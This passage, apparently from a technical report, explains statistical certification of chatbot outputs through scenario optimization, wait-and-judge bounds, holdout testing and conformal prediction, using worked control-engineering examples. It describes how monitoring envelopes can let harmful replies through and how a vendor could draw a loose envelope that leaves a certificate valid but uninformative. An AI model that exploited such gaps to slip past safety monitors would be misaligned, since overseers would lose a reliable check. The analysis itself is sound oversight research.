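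Another remedy is to fix the shape of the envelope first and then fit only its size. The company could estimate the center and tilt of an ellipsoid from last month's conversations, then draw new conversations and fit a single scaling factor, so d = 1. Each new conversation is scored by its distance from the center in units of the ellipsoid. At ε = 1% and β = 5%, this takes 299 new conversations, instead of 29.7 million for an ellipsoid fitted from scratch. The earlier conversations needn't come from the distribution being certified, because a badly estimated shape makes the envelope larger but doesn't make the certificate false.

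Engineers use the same idea with several scaling factors. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) start with an imperfect model of a machine and add just enough uncertainty for the model to reproduce every measured run. They represent the uncertainty by zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes built by adding line segments together. The engineer chooses the directions of the segments beforehand, and a linear program finds the lengths that give the smallest sets covering the data.

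The program also has auxiliary variables for each measured run, so its number of variables grows with the sample. Lützow and colleagues prove that only the scaling factors count towards d. The auxiliary variables merely show that a given run fits, and eliminating them leaves a convex problem in the scaling factors alone.

For a pendulum this gives d = 5, covering errors in the starting angle, starting speed, torque, disturbance and measurement noise. With 500 recorded runs, a new run fits the model with probability at least 95%, at a confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶. In 2,400 repetitions of the pendulum experiment with different sample sizes and notions of fit, the true coverage fell below the 99%-confidence bound five times; up to 24 times would have been acceptable.

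An industrial robot with six joints was harder because giving every source of error its own scaling factor would have meant a d of at least 24. The engineers grouped the errors and reduced d to 7 or 13, depending on how closely the model had to follow the robot. At ε = 1% and β = 5%, going from 24 to 7 cuts the required sample from 3,254 runs to 1,182. The engineers set the shared directions using two reserved recordings, which kept that choice separate from the data used for the bound. The drawback is that the program finds the smallest sets only within the chosen family, and a different family might contain much smaller ones.

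*Zono-Conformal Prediction* applies zonotopes to the outputs of neural networks. A zonotope can tilt, so it can represent the tendency of longer replies to contain more links, which an upright box cannot. The method inserts uncertain quantities into the network, so the prediction set can grow or shrink with the input. Adding too many uncertain quantities raises d and reduces coverage through overfitting, while selecting them poorly makes the sets needlessly large or leaves some data impossible to cover. The paper's rule is to include one uncertain quantity for every output and draw the rest at random from the network's parameters. This rule did better than both a purely random selection and a more elaborate algebraic one.

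Margin bounds keep all the fitted numbers but replace d by a measure of how comfortably the data fit. Lauer (2023), in *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension*, requires every test point to satisfy its constraint with a margin γ to spare. For constraints built from a single expression of a suitable form, the sufficient sample is

N = (2τΛ/γ + √(½ ln(1/β)))² / ε²,

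where τ limits the size of the data and Λ the size of the fitted quantities. The dimension does not appear, and the bound holds for every solution that respects the margin, even when the problem isn't convex.

This bound requires many samples at small ε because N grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. If τΛ/γ = 2, the formula gives about 273,000 conversations at ε = 1% and β = 5%. That is far below the 29.7 million for the embedding ellipsoid, but halving the margin raises it to about 851,000. The sample size can also still depend indirectly on the dimension, since Λ may grow as the ellipsoid gains parameters. A box doesn't benefit, because each of its 1,536 faces is a separate constraint that adds its own term to the bound. To get the margin, the company must in practice draw the envelope wider than the data require.

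In Lauer's example with ε = 3% and β = 0.1%, the margin bound improves on the classical one from d = 573. That comparison uses the simplified formula for the classical bound. With the exact binomial sum, the crossover is at about d = 1,040. Margin bounds are therefore worth considering for very large fits, but for ten or twenty features the convex theorem needs far fewer samples.

### Harmful outputs inside the envelope

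Suppose one embedding coordinate rises when a reply mentions household chemicals, and another rises when it gives step-by-step instructions. Real coordinates rarely have such clear meanings, but the geometry is the same. The test conversations include safety warnings about cleaning products, which are high on the first coordinate and low on the second, and furniture assembly guides, which are the reverse. The smallest box around both groups includes the corner where both coordinates are high. A recipe for making toxic gas from cleaning products would fall in that corner, and so inside the box, even though no test conversation was close to it.

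A convex hull would cut off the corner but still fill the gap between the two groups. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to convex hulls of reachable sets, which fill holes and join separate pieces. Even an envelope that followed each group closely would not solve the problem, because an embedding that mainly captures the topic may place "Never mix the descaler with bleach" next to "Mix the descaler with bleach", which shares almost all its words.

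The empty share of a box also grows quickly with dimension. If the test conversations fill a disk, the smallest box around them is 79% full. If they fill a ball in ten dimensions, the box is 0.25% full. The rest of its volume consists of combinations of features that never appeared in the tests, and any reply that lands there counts as contained.

The company could deliberately add empty space by fitting a ten-feature box to 2,784 conversations and then doubling its width along every feature. The new box would have 1,024 times the volume, and the claim of "at most 1% outside, with 95% confidence" would still be true. A vendor that wants a small ε therefore has an incentive to draw a loose envelope, and the buyer can't tell from the certificate whether it has done so.

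Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff report the size of their sets as well as their coverage, but volume is hard to interpret for a chatbot. A more useful measure would be how many known bad replies the envelope excludes. The company could collect 200 replies that its reviewers have judged harmful, compute their features, and count how many fall inside the envelope. If 190 do, an alarm that triggers only outside it would miss 95% of them, even with a valid certificate at ε = 1%.

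## Envelopes whose complexity is known only after fitting

The sample sizes for boxes and ellipsoids allow for the worst case, in which every fitted number has its own support scenario. Many fits have fewer support scenarios. In a box around a 768-number embedding, one very odd conversation may set the limits on dozens of coordinates, so the 1,536 limits may depend on far fewer than 1,536 conversations. The company can count these conversations only after fitting the box.

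*Risk and complexity in scenario optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2019) developed a theory that turns this count, called the complexity of the fit and written k, into a risk level. The company fits the envelope, counts the conversations that determine it, and only then reads off ε, an approach scenario theorists call "wait-and-judge". Garatti and Campi proved that k and V are closely tied whatever the distribution, so the company can use k to bound V, which it can't observe.

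### Reading the risk off the count

Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, give the current form of the bound along with open-source software that applies it. They state it as a polynomial equation for each k. After some rearranging, ε(k) is the only v strictly between 0 and 1 for which

N v × P(exactly k violations) = β × P(more than k violations),

where both probabilities are for N independent draws that each have a probability v of being a violation.

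The table applies this to the company's 4,000 conversations with β at one in 100,000. The last column gives the convex theorem's bound for comparison.

| Envelope | Support scenarios found | Wait-and-judge bound | Convex theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box over 10 features | 12 | 0.98% | 1.1% |
| Box over 10 features | 20 | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Box over a 768-number embedding | 600 | 18% | 42% |
| Box over a 768-number embedding | 1,536 | 43% | 42% |

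With 12 support scenarios, the ten-feature box meets the 1% target that it narrowly missed before. With all 20, waiting to count them makes the bound slightly worse, because it must hold for every count the company might have seen. The two bounds cross at about 15 support scenarios. A company that plans to quote the lower of the two should compute each with β/2.

The bound can't be made much tighter. Some problems always have exactly 20 support scenarios, and in those problems V follows the Beta distribution from the convex theorem. Any valid rule must therefore assign at least 1.1% to a count of 20. Garatti and Campi use this comparison to argue that a user loses little by not knowing the distribution.

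Wait-and-judge also gives a certificate for the convex hull, which the convex theorem couldn't cover. The hull's support scenarios are its corners, so a hull in two features with 12 corners has a bound of 0.98%, the same as the box with 12 support scenarios. In 30 independent features, about 94% of the conversations are corners and the bound is above 90%, so the company can tell from its own data that the hull is useless.

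### What the count has to include

Garatti and Campi's first theorem requires everything the convex theorem does, plus non-degeneracy, meaning that the support scenarios alone must reproduce the fit. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) notes that for convex problems non-degeneracy often amounts to the probability not being concentrated on particular values.

Chatbot features easily violate that condition. Suppose thirty conversations share the highest harm score in the test, 0.5. Deleting any one of them leaves the limit unchanged, so none is a support scenario by the one-at-a-time test, but deleting all thirty lowers the limit. The correct count is one, because keeping any one of them is enough to reproduce the limit. In general, complexity is the size of the smallest group of scenarios that reproduces the fit.

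With this definition, the upper bound no longer needs non-degeneracy or convexity. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, list the conditions that remain:

- the order of the scenarios doesn't affect the fit;
- adding scenarios that the envelope already contains leaves it unchanged;
- adding a scenario that falls outside always changes it.

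An envelope made of two separate boxes can meet all three conditions even though it isn't convex, but only if the company finds the best pair of boxes every time. If the search sometimes stops at a worse pair, adding a conversation that already falls inside the envelope could change it, which would break the second condition.

Finding the smallest group can be slow. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) describes the computation time as typically exponential in N. A faster method is for the company to go through its conversations one by one, permanently deleting each one whose removal leaves the envelope unchanged. The conversations that remain reproduce the envelope, and their number is at least the complexity. Since ε(k) rises with k, using an overcount still gives a valid bound.

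*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) tested bounds of this kind on a power-scheduling problem, solving it 12 times with half of the weekday demand data from different three-month periods. It used the other half to estimate the actual risk, and every bound was above the estimate.

### An interval around k/N

Under non-degeneracy, Garatti and Campi also obtain a lower limit on V, so the company can say that it is close to k/N. Suppose 5% of the scenarios are support scenarios and β is one in 100,000. The interval for V runs from 2.2% to 9.5% with 1,000 scenarios, from 3.4% to 7.1% with 4,000, and from 4.6% to 5.4% with 100,000.

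Garatti and Campi, in *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach*, derived how fast the risk interval narrows as the number of samples N grows. For a fixed complexity k, both ends approach k/N at a rate of 1/N. If k grows in proportion to N, the width shrinks roughly as ln(N)/√N, close to the 1/√N rate at which a sample average converges.

The lower limit is less robust than the upper limit. If several test conversations share the top score on the harm scale, V is zero and a positive lower limit would be false. Wooding and colleagues' software checks the sample for such problems but can't check scenarios that haven't been drawn, so they leave it to the user to decide whether the lower limit applies. The upper limit matters more for a safety claim, though a lower limit would help a client spot an envelope that is too loose to be informative.

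### Two limits and twenty conversations

The older formula requires k to be fixed in advance, so inserting the observed count into it instead of using the new equation is a mistake. Calafiore shows what goes wrong with an example small enough to solve exactly.

Suppose the company tests 20 conversations and sets an upper limit on each of two independent, continuous harm scores. If one conversation has the highest value on both scores, it is the only support scenario. Otherwise there are two. The fixed-size formula gives V an average of k/(N + 1), which is 0.048 for one support scenario and 0.095 for two. The true average is 0.093 in both cases.

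V depends on how high the two limits are. When the scores are independent, the height of the limits doesn't depend on whether a single conversation set both, so the smaller count doesn't mean the company has a better envelope.

The error is larger in the tail. For k = 1, the fixed-size formula implies that V should exceed 13.9% in only 5% of samples, but among samples with one support scenario, V exceeds it about 20% of the time. Such samples are rare, since one conversation has the highest value on both scores with probability 1/20. If the company always inserted the observed count into the formula, its certificate would therefore be false in only 5.3% of all samples, instead of 5%. The wait-and-judge bound avoids this excess by setting a much higher limit on V when the count is small. For one support scenario out of 20, the limit is 29%.

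Calafiore's second example is an envelope with a staircase edge. A new pair of scores is inside if at least one test conversation scored as high or higher on both. Unlike a box, this envelope includes the corner where both scores are high only if a test conversation reached it, so it would exclude the recipe for toxic gas that fell inside the box around warnings and assembly guides. The test conversations that no other conversation equals or exceeds on both scores, known as the Pareto frontier, define the boundary. The table gives the average V for 20 conversations with independent, uniformly distributed scores.

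| Envelope | Boundary conversations | True average V | Fixed-size formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two upper limits | 1 | 0.093 | 0.048 |
| Two upper limits | 2 | 0.093 | 0.095 |
| Staircase | 1 | 0.093 | 0.048 |
| Staircase | 3 | 0.157 | 0.143 |
| Staircase | 4 | 0.187 | 0.190 |
| Staircase | 9 | 0.315 | 0.429 |

The formula is too optimistic for short frontiers and too pessimistic for long ones, so a company can't fix it with a safety margin in one direction. For three boundary conversations, Calafiore also simulated 160,000 samples. The 95th percentile of V was 0.295, compared with 0.283 from the fixed-size formula.

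### The exact law

Calafiore derives the true averages from two conditions on the boundary, the set of test conversations responsible for the envelope. Neither mentions convexity.

The first condition, boundary equivalence, applies when the company holds back some conversations and fits the envelope to the rest. The held-back conversations must all fall inside that envelope exactly when none of them belongs to the boundary of the full set. The second condition, projectivity, is that deleting conversations that are not on the boundary doesn't change which ones are on it.

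Let p_n(k) be the probability that a sample of n conversations has k of them on the boundary. Calafiore calls these probabilities, taken across all sample sizes, the complexity profile. When both conditions hold and the conversations are i.i.d.,

P(the next M conversations all fall inside, given k) = [p_{N+M}(k) / p_N(k)] × [C(N, k) / C(N + M, k)].

The second factor is the chance that a random split puts the whole boundary among the tests, as in the pooling argument. The first factor is new. It is needed because the new conversations can all fall inside the envelope only if the pooled set has the same boundary as the tests, and a boundary of size k may be more or less common in the larger pooled set than in the tests alone.

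Setting M = 1 gives the chance that the next conversation falls inside the envelope, which is one minus the average V. For the staircase with three boundary conversations, the first factor is 0.983 and the second is 18/21, so their product is 0.843 and V averages 0.157. For the two upper limits, p_n(1) is 1/n and p_n(2) is 1 − 1/n. The product is (20/21) × (20/21) for one support scenario and (400/399) × (19/21) for two. Both equal 0.907, so V averages 0.093.

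If the profile doesn't change with the sample size, the first factor is 1 and V again follows a Beta distribution. This holds for a single threshold with a fixed number of discards, where the boundary always has the same size.

### The largest gap on a circle

The formula can fail even when an envelope contains every test point and has an obvious boundary. In Calafiore's counterexample, N points fall uniformly at random on a circle, and the rule accepts everything except the largest gap between neighboring points. The formula fails with k = 2, which seems the natural choice because two points mark the ends of the gap.

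V is the length of the largest gap as a share of the circle. The N gaps add up to the whole circle, so the largest is always longer than 1/N. With 20 points, V always exceeds 5%, but the formula for k = 2 gives a probability of at most 74% for this. The average largest gap is 18% of the circle, compared with 9.5% from the formula.

The two end points fail the projectivity condition because deleting some of the other points can merge two other gaps into one larger than the original, which changes the envelope. The other points matter because they rule out a larger gap elsewhere.

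The chatbot company could easily make this mistake. Suppose its replies are either very short or very long, and it covers their lengths with two intervals of the smallest possible total width, which means taking the full range and cutting out the largest gap. Four conversations mark the ends of the intervals, but refitting to those four alone could give a different fit, because dropping the other conversations may leave a wider gap inside one of the intervals.

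Wait-and-judge still works for such envelopes if the company counts every conversation needed to reproduce the fit, but the bound can be very loose. With 20 points on the circle and a largest gap of 18%, it takes at least six points to keep every other gap shorter than the largest. With 4,000 points, the largest gap averages 0.22% of the circle, and keeping the others shorter takes about 450 points. The resulting bound is above 11%, roughly fifty times the true V.

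### What the no-go theorem rules out

Suppose the company has found 12 support scenarios and wants to claim that, among samples with 12 support scenarios, V exceeds the company's limit at most one time in 100,000. Calafiore proves that no such claim can hold for every distribution and every fitting rule unless the limit is 100%.

For any sample size N, any count k from 1 to N, and any q below 1, the theorem gives a rule that contains all its test points and can be reproduced from k of them, but whose violation probability V is above q whenever the count is k. The scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rule almost always accepts every score, and the count is zero. If all N scores fall below some small number δ, the rule accepts only the scores below δ and k tiny intervals elsewhere, whose positions encode the k lowest scores. The count is then k, and nearly every new score falls outside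 the accepted region.

That rule is artificial, but Garatti and Campi had already found the same obstruction in an ordinary convex problem with two fitted numbers, in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*. In their problem, scenarios are either common or rare. A single support scenario occurs only in the very unlikely event that the sample contains at most one common scenario, and the solution then fails for practically all the common ones. If rare scenarios make up 1% of the population, finding one support scenario means that V is at least 99%, even though such a low count looks reassuring.

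With 20 scenarios, the probability of that sample is about 2 × 10⁻³⁷, which is why the wait-and-judge guarantee can still hold. Its β is the total probability, over all possible counts, of drawing a sample whose count leads to a false limit. A high V together with a low count is rare enough to fit within β. The no-go theorem applies when we consider only samples with one particular count, however rare they are.

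The company can therefore say that its procedure of sampling, fitting and counting produces a false limit at most one time in 100,000. It can insert its own count of 12 and publish 0.98%, provided it presents β as the failure rate of the whole procedure. Garatti and Campi distinguish judging the way solutions are obtained from judging the solution at hand. A client may find a claim about the procedure less satisfying, but the certificates for single thresholds and boxes are claims of the same kind.

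If Calafiore's two conditions hold and the boundary is known never to have more than s members, the binomial sum with s in place of d is also a valid bound over the whole procedure. For two limits and 20 conversations, s is 2 and the sum gives a 95% bound of 21.6%, which V exceeds in 4.5% of samples. The value of s has to come from the structure of the envelope, because a company that has never seen more than 12 support scenarios hasn't established that 13 are impossible.

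To get a guarantee for the observed count, the company needs some knowledge of the complexity profile. Calafiore lists three sources: an exact formula, structural facts that restrict the profile, and simulation. If a simulator can generate fresh samples, about 30,000 runs at each of two sample sizes are enough to estimate both probabilities to within one percentage point at 99% confidence. A chatbot company rarely has a simulator that accurately reproduces its users' behavior, and an error in the simulator would carry over to the certificate. Garatti and Campi use a Bayesian approach to show that a mild prior belief about how complexity is distributed can support strong conditional claims. They find that people with different priors reach similar conclusions after seeing the same count, but the result then depends on the prior as well as the data.

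### Certifying a property after the fit

Once the company has its envelope, it may want to know something it didn't consider when fitting, such as whether it could shrink the ten-feature box by 20% on every side and still contain most conversations. It could test the smaller box on fresh data. It can't simply treat the old conversations as fresh, because they determined where the box lies.

Carè and colleagues show how to reuse them. The company counts the support scenarios plus every other scenario that fails the new property, and uses the total as k. Suppose 100 of the 4,000 conversations fall outside the smaller box, including the 12 support scenarios on the faces of the original box. Then k is 12 + 88 = 100, and with β at one in 100,000, the violation probability of the smaller box is at most 4.0%.

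The proof treats the envelope and the number of failures as a single result. If a new conversation falls outside the original envelope, the envelope changes. If it falls inside but fails the new property, the number of failures goes up. Otherwise, the pair stays the same. The pair therefore meets the three conditions for wait-and-judge, even though the new property wasn't used to fit the envelope.

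Carè and colleagues applied this to a controller for the sideways motion of an aircraft with seven uncertain parameters, using 2,000 scenarios and a β of one in ten million. Four support scenarios determined the controller, and its guaranteed cost, a measure of deviation and control effort, was 12.04. At most 1.5% of possible aircraft violate the design requirement behind that figure. They then considered a cost 20% lower, 9.63. Another 71 scenarios failed this stricter requirement, for a total of at most 75, so no more than 6.9% of possible aircraft exceed the lower cost.

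The method also helps when the real goal is too hard to optimize directly. In a second example, Carè and colleagues designed a controller to make an inverted pendulum settle quickly without swinging too much. They optimized a simpler goal and checked the real one afterwards. The total was 199 out of 2,000, which bounds the failure rate at about 14%. When they accepted a settling time about 75% longer, the total fell to 14 and the bound to 2.2%. A chatbot company could likewise fit a simple box and then check a rule that would have made the fitting problem too hard to solve.

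A company that wants to check several properties has to divide β among them in advance, as it would for several envelopes, but it can check many. Carè and colleagues bounded a controller's performance at 100 thresholds, with β at one in ten million for each, which gave limits on the entire distribution with a total β of one in 100,000. In a check with 100,000 new simulated systems, the true distribution lay between the limits.

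An ordinary binomial bound is enough for properties that don't depend on the envelope. For example, if reviewers find the wrong refund deadline in 120 of the 4,000 conversations, the bound on the error's live rate is 4.3%. Post-design certification helps slightly when the company wants one statement about both problems. If none of the 120 is a support scenario, the errors and support scenarios total 132, and at most 5.0% of live conversations either leave the ten-feature box or misquote the deadline. Adding the separate bounds would give 5.3% and use β twice.

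## Oscillator and quadrotor experiments: fresh test data against reused data

With wait-and-judge, the company fits and certifies the envelope on the same conversations. With the holdout method, it fits the envelope to one sample, freezes it, and then counts how many conversations in a fresh sample fall outside it. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on simulated machines. The holdout method gave smaller bounds on V and took far less computing time.

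### Binomial tail inversion

Each fresh conversation falls outside the frozen envelope with probability V, independently of the others, so testing M of them is like tossing a biased coin M times. If k fall outside, the upper bound on V is the largest v for which

Σ C(M, j) vʲ (1 − v)ᴹ⁻ʲ ≥ β, summed over j from 0 to k.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer violations when the violation probability is v. It falls as v rises, so a computer can find the v at which the two sides are equal almost instantly. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this calculation binomial tail inversion.

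The company may compute the bound after it has the count k. For any true value of V, the bound is too low only if k is at or below a certain number, and the probability of such a low count is less than β.

At ε = 1% and β = 5%, 299 fresh conversations are enough if none falls outside, 473 if one does, and 628 if two do. These figures come from the convex theorem's sum with k + 1 in place of d, where k is the number of conversations that fall outside. A fresh test with 2,784 conversations, the number used to certify a ten-feature box, would allow 19 to fall outside.

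The calculation doesn't depend on the envelope's dimension, so 299 fresh conversations can certify an ellipsoid over the full embedding as easily as a single limit. The envelope could also be a neural network, or a pair of boxes found by a search that sometimes stops too early, which wait-and-judge can't handle.

Langford warns against the common shortcut of using the observed error rate plus or minus two standard deviations as a confidence interval. If a test finds no errors, that interval has zero width, as though the tester had proved that errors never happen.

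The company must fix the size of the test in advance. Suppose it tests 299 conversations, finds one violation, and adds 174 more to reach the 473 needed for a certificate with one violation. If V is just over 1%, allowing this extension raises the probability of a false certificate from 5% to 7.6%, and allowing another extension to 628 raises it to 9.3%. Planning a longer test from the start is a better way to keep a good envelope from failing by chance. An envelope with V = 0.2% passes the 299-conversation test only 55% of the time, but it passes a 628-conversation test that allows two violations 87% of the time.

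The company must also commit to the envelope before it sees the test data. Langford describes this as a game in which a learner commits to a classifier and a verifier then draws the examples. The chatbot company's client could act as the verifier and draw the conversations itself, without repeating the fit or counting support scenarios.

In a holdout test, a few points often fall outside the envelope. The company can enlarge the envelope to include them and keep the certificate, because V can't rise if the new envelope contains all of the old one. If the company refits the envelope from scratch, it needs a new test.

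### Fitting a useful envelope still takes data

Fresh data make the violation probability V easy to measure, but V can still be large. For example, nearly every new conversation falls outside a convex hull over 50 independent features, so a holdout test of that hull would give a valid bound on V that is too close to 1 to be useful.

A box over the full embedding is less extreme, but its average V can be as high as 1,536/(N + 1). If every limit has its own support scenario, the company needs about 154,000 conversations to fit the box and bring that average down to 1%. It could instead widen the box until it passes, but that would let in more bad replies.

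Dimension also matters if a client wants to know how far outside the envelope a violation could go. Dietrich and colleagues consider a function on a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, where a positive value means a violation. They show that if the function changes by at most L per unit of distance and is positive on at most a share ε of the ball, it can still reach a height of L × ε^(1/d). With L = 1 and ε = 1%, that is 0.1 in two dimensions, 0.63 in ten and 0.91 in fifty. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/M, keeping the height below a limit γ takes on the order of (L/γ)ᵈ samples. This calculation also requires a value for L, and nobody has a trustworthy one for a chatbot.

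### The two machines

Dietrich and colleagues first simulated a Duffing oscillator, a standard example of a system that can behave chaotically. They drew its starting position and speed uniformly from narrow ranges, ran the simulation for 100 units of time and recorded the final state. They then simulated a simplified quadrotor drone for five seconds with random thrust and angle commands. Its six state variables were horizontal position, altitude, tilt and the rate of change of each.

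Each envelope used radial basis functions, which are bumps that peak at a center and fade with distance. A state is inside the envelope if the heights of the bumps there add up to at least 0.25. An optimizer made the bumps as narrow as possible while keeping every sample used for fitting inside. The oscillator's envelope had two bumps and the quadrotor's had three.

Each method had 3,000 samples in all, with β set to one in a billion. For holdout, the researchers tried nine splits of the samples between fitting and testing. The table shows six of these splits, and its last row shows wait-and-judge.

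| Fitting samples | Fresh test samples | Oscillator: bound on V | Quadrotor: bound on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 77.6% | 76.5% |
| 100 | 2,900 | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 2,990 | 10 | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| 3,000 | none | 3.5% | 5.1% |

An envelope fitted to only ten samples is much too small. Keeping only ten samples for testing gives a weak bound however good the envelope is, because the formula returns 87.4% even when none of the ten falls outside. The best splits lie in between. Their envelopes were about the same size as the wait-and-judge envelopes, so their smaller bounds did not come from looser envelopes.

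The oscillator's bound of 1.8% corresponds to two violations among 1,500 test samples, and the quadrotor's bound of 1.9% to seven among 2,000. Both bounds are this large mainly because β is so small. At β = 5%, the oscillator's two violations would give a bound of 0.42%.

Picking the lowest of nine bounds after seeing the results requires dividing β by nine, which raises the two bounds only slightly, to 1.9% and 2.0%. A company that fixes its split in advance doesn't need this correction.

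Holdout took 10 to 15 seconds on the oscillator and 35 to 50 seconds on the quadrotor, compared with about 22 minutes and 5.5 hours for wait-and-judge. To find the support scenarios, wait-and-judge removed each of the 3,000 samples in turn and refitted the envelope. For a box, the company can mostly identify them by checking which samples lie on the faces, so the difference in time would be much smaller.

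In a third experiment, Dietrich and colleagues fitted a tube around the whole path of a simple system and counted a violation if a path left the tube at any moment. This is like counting a chatbot conversation as a violation if any single reply leaves the envelope. With 1,500 paths for fitting and 1,500 for testing, 138 test paths fell outside the tube and the bound was 14.4%. The run took nearly five minutes. They didn't try wait-and-judge here because it required too much computation. At that pace, 3,000 refits would take about ten days.

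Holdout doesn't always give the lower bound. By the wait-and-judge formula given earlier, an envelope fitted to 3,000 samples with 12 support scenarios has a bound of 1.7%, which would have been lower than holdout's best result on the oscillator. Holdout has the clearest advantage when reproducing the fit takes many scenarios but V is small. For the rule that cuts out the largest gap on a circle, wait-and-judge with 4,000 points gave a bound above 11%. If the company fitted the rule to 2,000 points and tested it on the other 2,000, it would typically see about eight violations and could certify a bound of 1.4% at a β of one in 100,000.

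### Adding conformal prediction to the comparison

In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) compared holdout, conformal prediction, and scenario optimization that discards samples. All three can show that V is at most ε with confidence 1 − β. Holdout keeps the envelope fixed and computes ε from the number of violations. The other two adjust the envelope's edge using the ranked scores of a second sample. They produce the same envelope when they discard the same number of samples, because setting a conformal threshold amounts to discarding the samples with the highest scores.

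The user has to fix the conformal target rate, like the number of discards, before seeing the data. To make use of the observed number of violations k all the same, Dietrich and colleagues give an equal share of β to every possible count from 0 to K, the number of calibration samples:

- holdout: ε is the value that a Beta(k + 1, K − k) variable stays below with probability 1 − β;
- conformal prediction: ε is the value that the same variable stays below with probability 1 − β/(K + 1).

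The conformal bound is therefore always higher than the holdout bound. To measure the difference, they fitted an ellipsoid to 1,500 oscillator samples and ran 50 trials with β at one in a billion. With 1,500 fresh samples, the average bound was 2.26% for holdout and 2.80% for conformal prediction. With 15,000, the averages were 0.73% and 0.84%.

They also calibrated a conformal envelope so that V would be within half a percentage point of 5%, which took 72,347 samples. Scenario optimization with the same number of samples discarded 3,231 of them and gave an almost identical ellipsoid. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the calibration took 1,047 samples, but the two ellipsoids differed visibly. Conformal prediction reduced the volume by 3.2 units, while scenario optimization discarded six samples and reduced it by 0.2.

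The figure of 72,347 is high because it requires V to be between 4.5% and 5.5%. A conformal safety certificate needs only an upper bound on V. To certify that V is at most 5% at the same β, 405 scores are enough if the company sets its limit at the highest score.

Dietrich and colleagues recommend holdout for getting a tight bound with few assumptions, and scenario optimization for fitting and certifying together. They consider conformal prediction useful mainly for adjusting a poor envelope, although discarding samples can do this with less data.

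### A conformal rate chosen after the count

The 2026 comparison also identifies an error in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023). Lin and Bansal used a neural network to mark out regions from which simulated vehicles should be able to avoid collisions. They sampled N starting states from such a region, counted the k that were unsafe, and set the conformal error rate to (k + 1)/(N + 1), so the rate depended on the count. This is the study O'Sullivan and colleagues criticized over its discards.

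*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) explains the problem with an example with only two test samples. In chatbot terms, suppose 95% of conversations are harmful and the company tests two. The paper's conformal rule predicts "harmless" for the next conversation unless both tests were harmful, in which case it predicts "harmless or harmful". The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 81%, the prediction will be right for at least 10% of new conversations. The guarantee holds because both tests are harmful 90% of the time, and the prediction then includes both possible labels.

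Now suppose one test was harmless and the other harmful, so the rule predicts "harmless". The theorem guarantees how often the rule's predictions are good enough, and in this example they are good enough only when the rule makes the empty prediction. The company therefore can't use the theorem to conclude, with 81% confidence, that at most 90% of conversations are harmful.

Coppola and Mazo recommend binomial intervals instead. For one harmful conversation out of two, binomial tail inversion at 81% confidence also gives an upper limit of 90%. This method justifies the 90% limit because it assigns a limit to every possible count: 56% for none, 90% for one and 100% for two. If the true share of harmful conversations is 95%, the limit is too low whenever at least one of the two is harmless. The probability of that is 9.75%, within the 19% that 81% confidence permits.

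In the original study, Lin and Bansal's final formula is identical to binomial tail inversion. In one of their examples, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states were unsafe, and they concluded with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the region was safe. A binomial bound gives the same result if they fixed the region before sampling the states.

### When samples or judgments are scarce

Holdout works well on simulators because another thousand samples are easy to generate. Dietrich and colleagues name data availability as holdout's biggest limitation. When every sample requires a flight test or a robot run, setting half aside makes both the fit and the certificate worse.

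According to Carè and colleagues, the distinctive feature of the scenario approach is that it needs no separate test set. With four support scenarios among 2,000, their aircraft controller had a bound of 1.5%. If they had designed the controller on 1,000 scenarios and tested it on the other 1,000, the bound at the same β would have been 1.6% with no violations, or 2.6% with about four, which is the more likely result. Similarly, fitting and certifying the chatbot company's ten-feature box on all 4,000 conversations gives a bound of 1.1%. An even split gives 2.3% with 20 violations, about as many as the company should expect if every face has its own support scenario.

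A language model can produce thousands of conversations quickly, but an expert may need ten minutes to decide whether one of them is harmful. Holdout suits this situation as long as software can compute the features. The company can fit its envelope to 100,000 conversations that nobody has read, freeze it, and send only fresh test conversations to the experts. It can count a conversation as a violation if it falls outside the envelope or an expert judges it harmful, so one bound covers both. Experts can skip conversations outside the envelope, because those already count as violations. If 299 test conversations produce no violations, the company can certify a violation rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence after about 50 hours of expert time, however many features the envelope has.

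Reusing the data is better when the features are the experts' own judgments. Suppose the experts give each conversation a finely graded severity score, and the company wants to set a limit at the highest score. Each conversation used for fitting now also takes ten minutes to review. By reusing the data, the company can set the limit and certify it at 1% with the same 299 reviews. With a holdout set, it would need another 299 reviews and would have only a 50% chance that none of the new scores exceeded the limit.

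## Certificates computed for language models

Researchers have computed statistical certificates for language models, but most of these don't use an envelope. The researchers decide in advance what counts as harmful, sample outputs, have a judge label each one, and bound the harm rate by binomial tail inversion, as in the holdout tests on simulated machines. V is the probability that the judge would label a fresh output harmful. The meaning of such a certificate depends on what varied between the draws, how many draws there were, and how reliable the judge was.

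A search of preprints since 2025 on the scenario approach and language models found no envelope fitted to a model's general outputs, but one search is not enough to show that none exists. The closest match was *GenCtrl* (2026), which treats a dialogue as a control system. It samples starting states and user inputs at random to estimate the set of outputs the dialogue can reach, with a bound on the number of samples. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) applies the convex scenario theorem to distributions that change in response to the decision, a problem that arises with guardrails.

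### Random conversations about a fixed target

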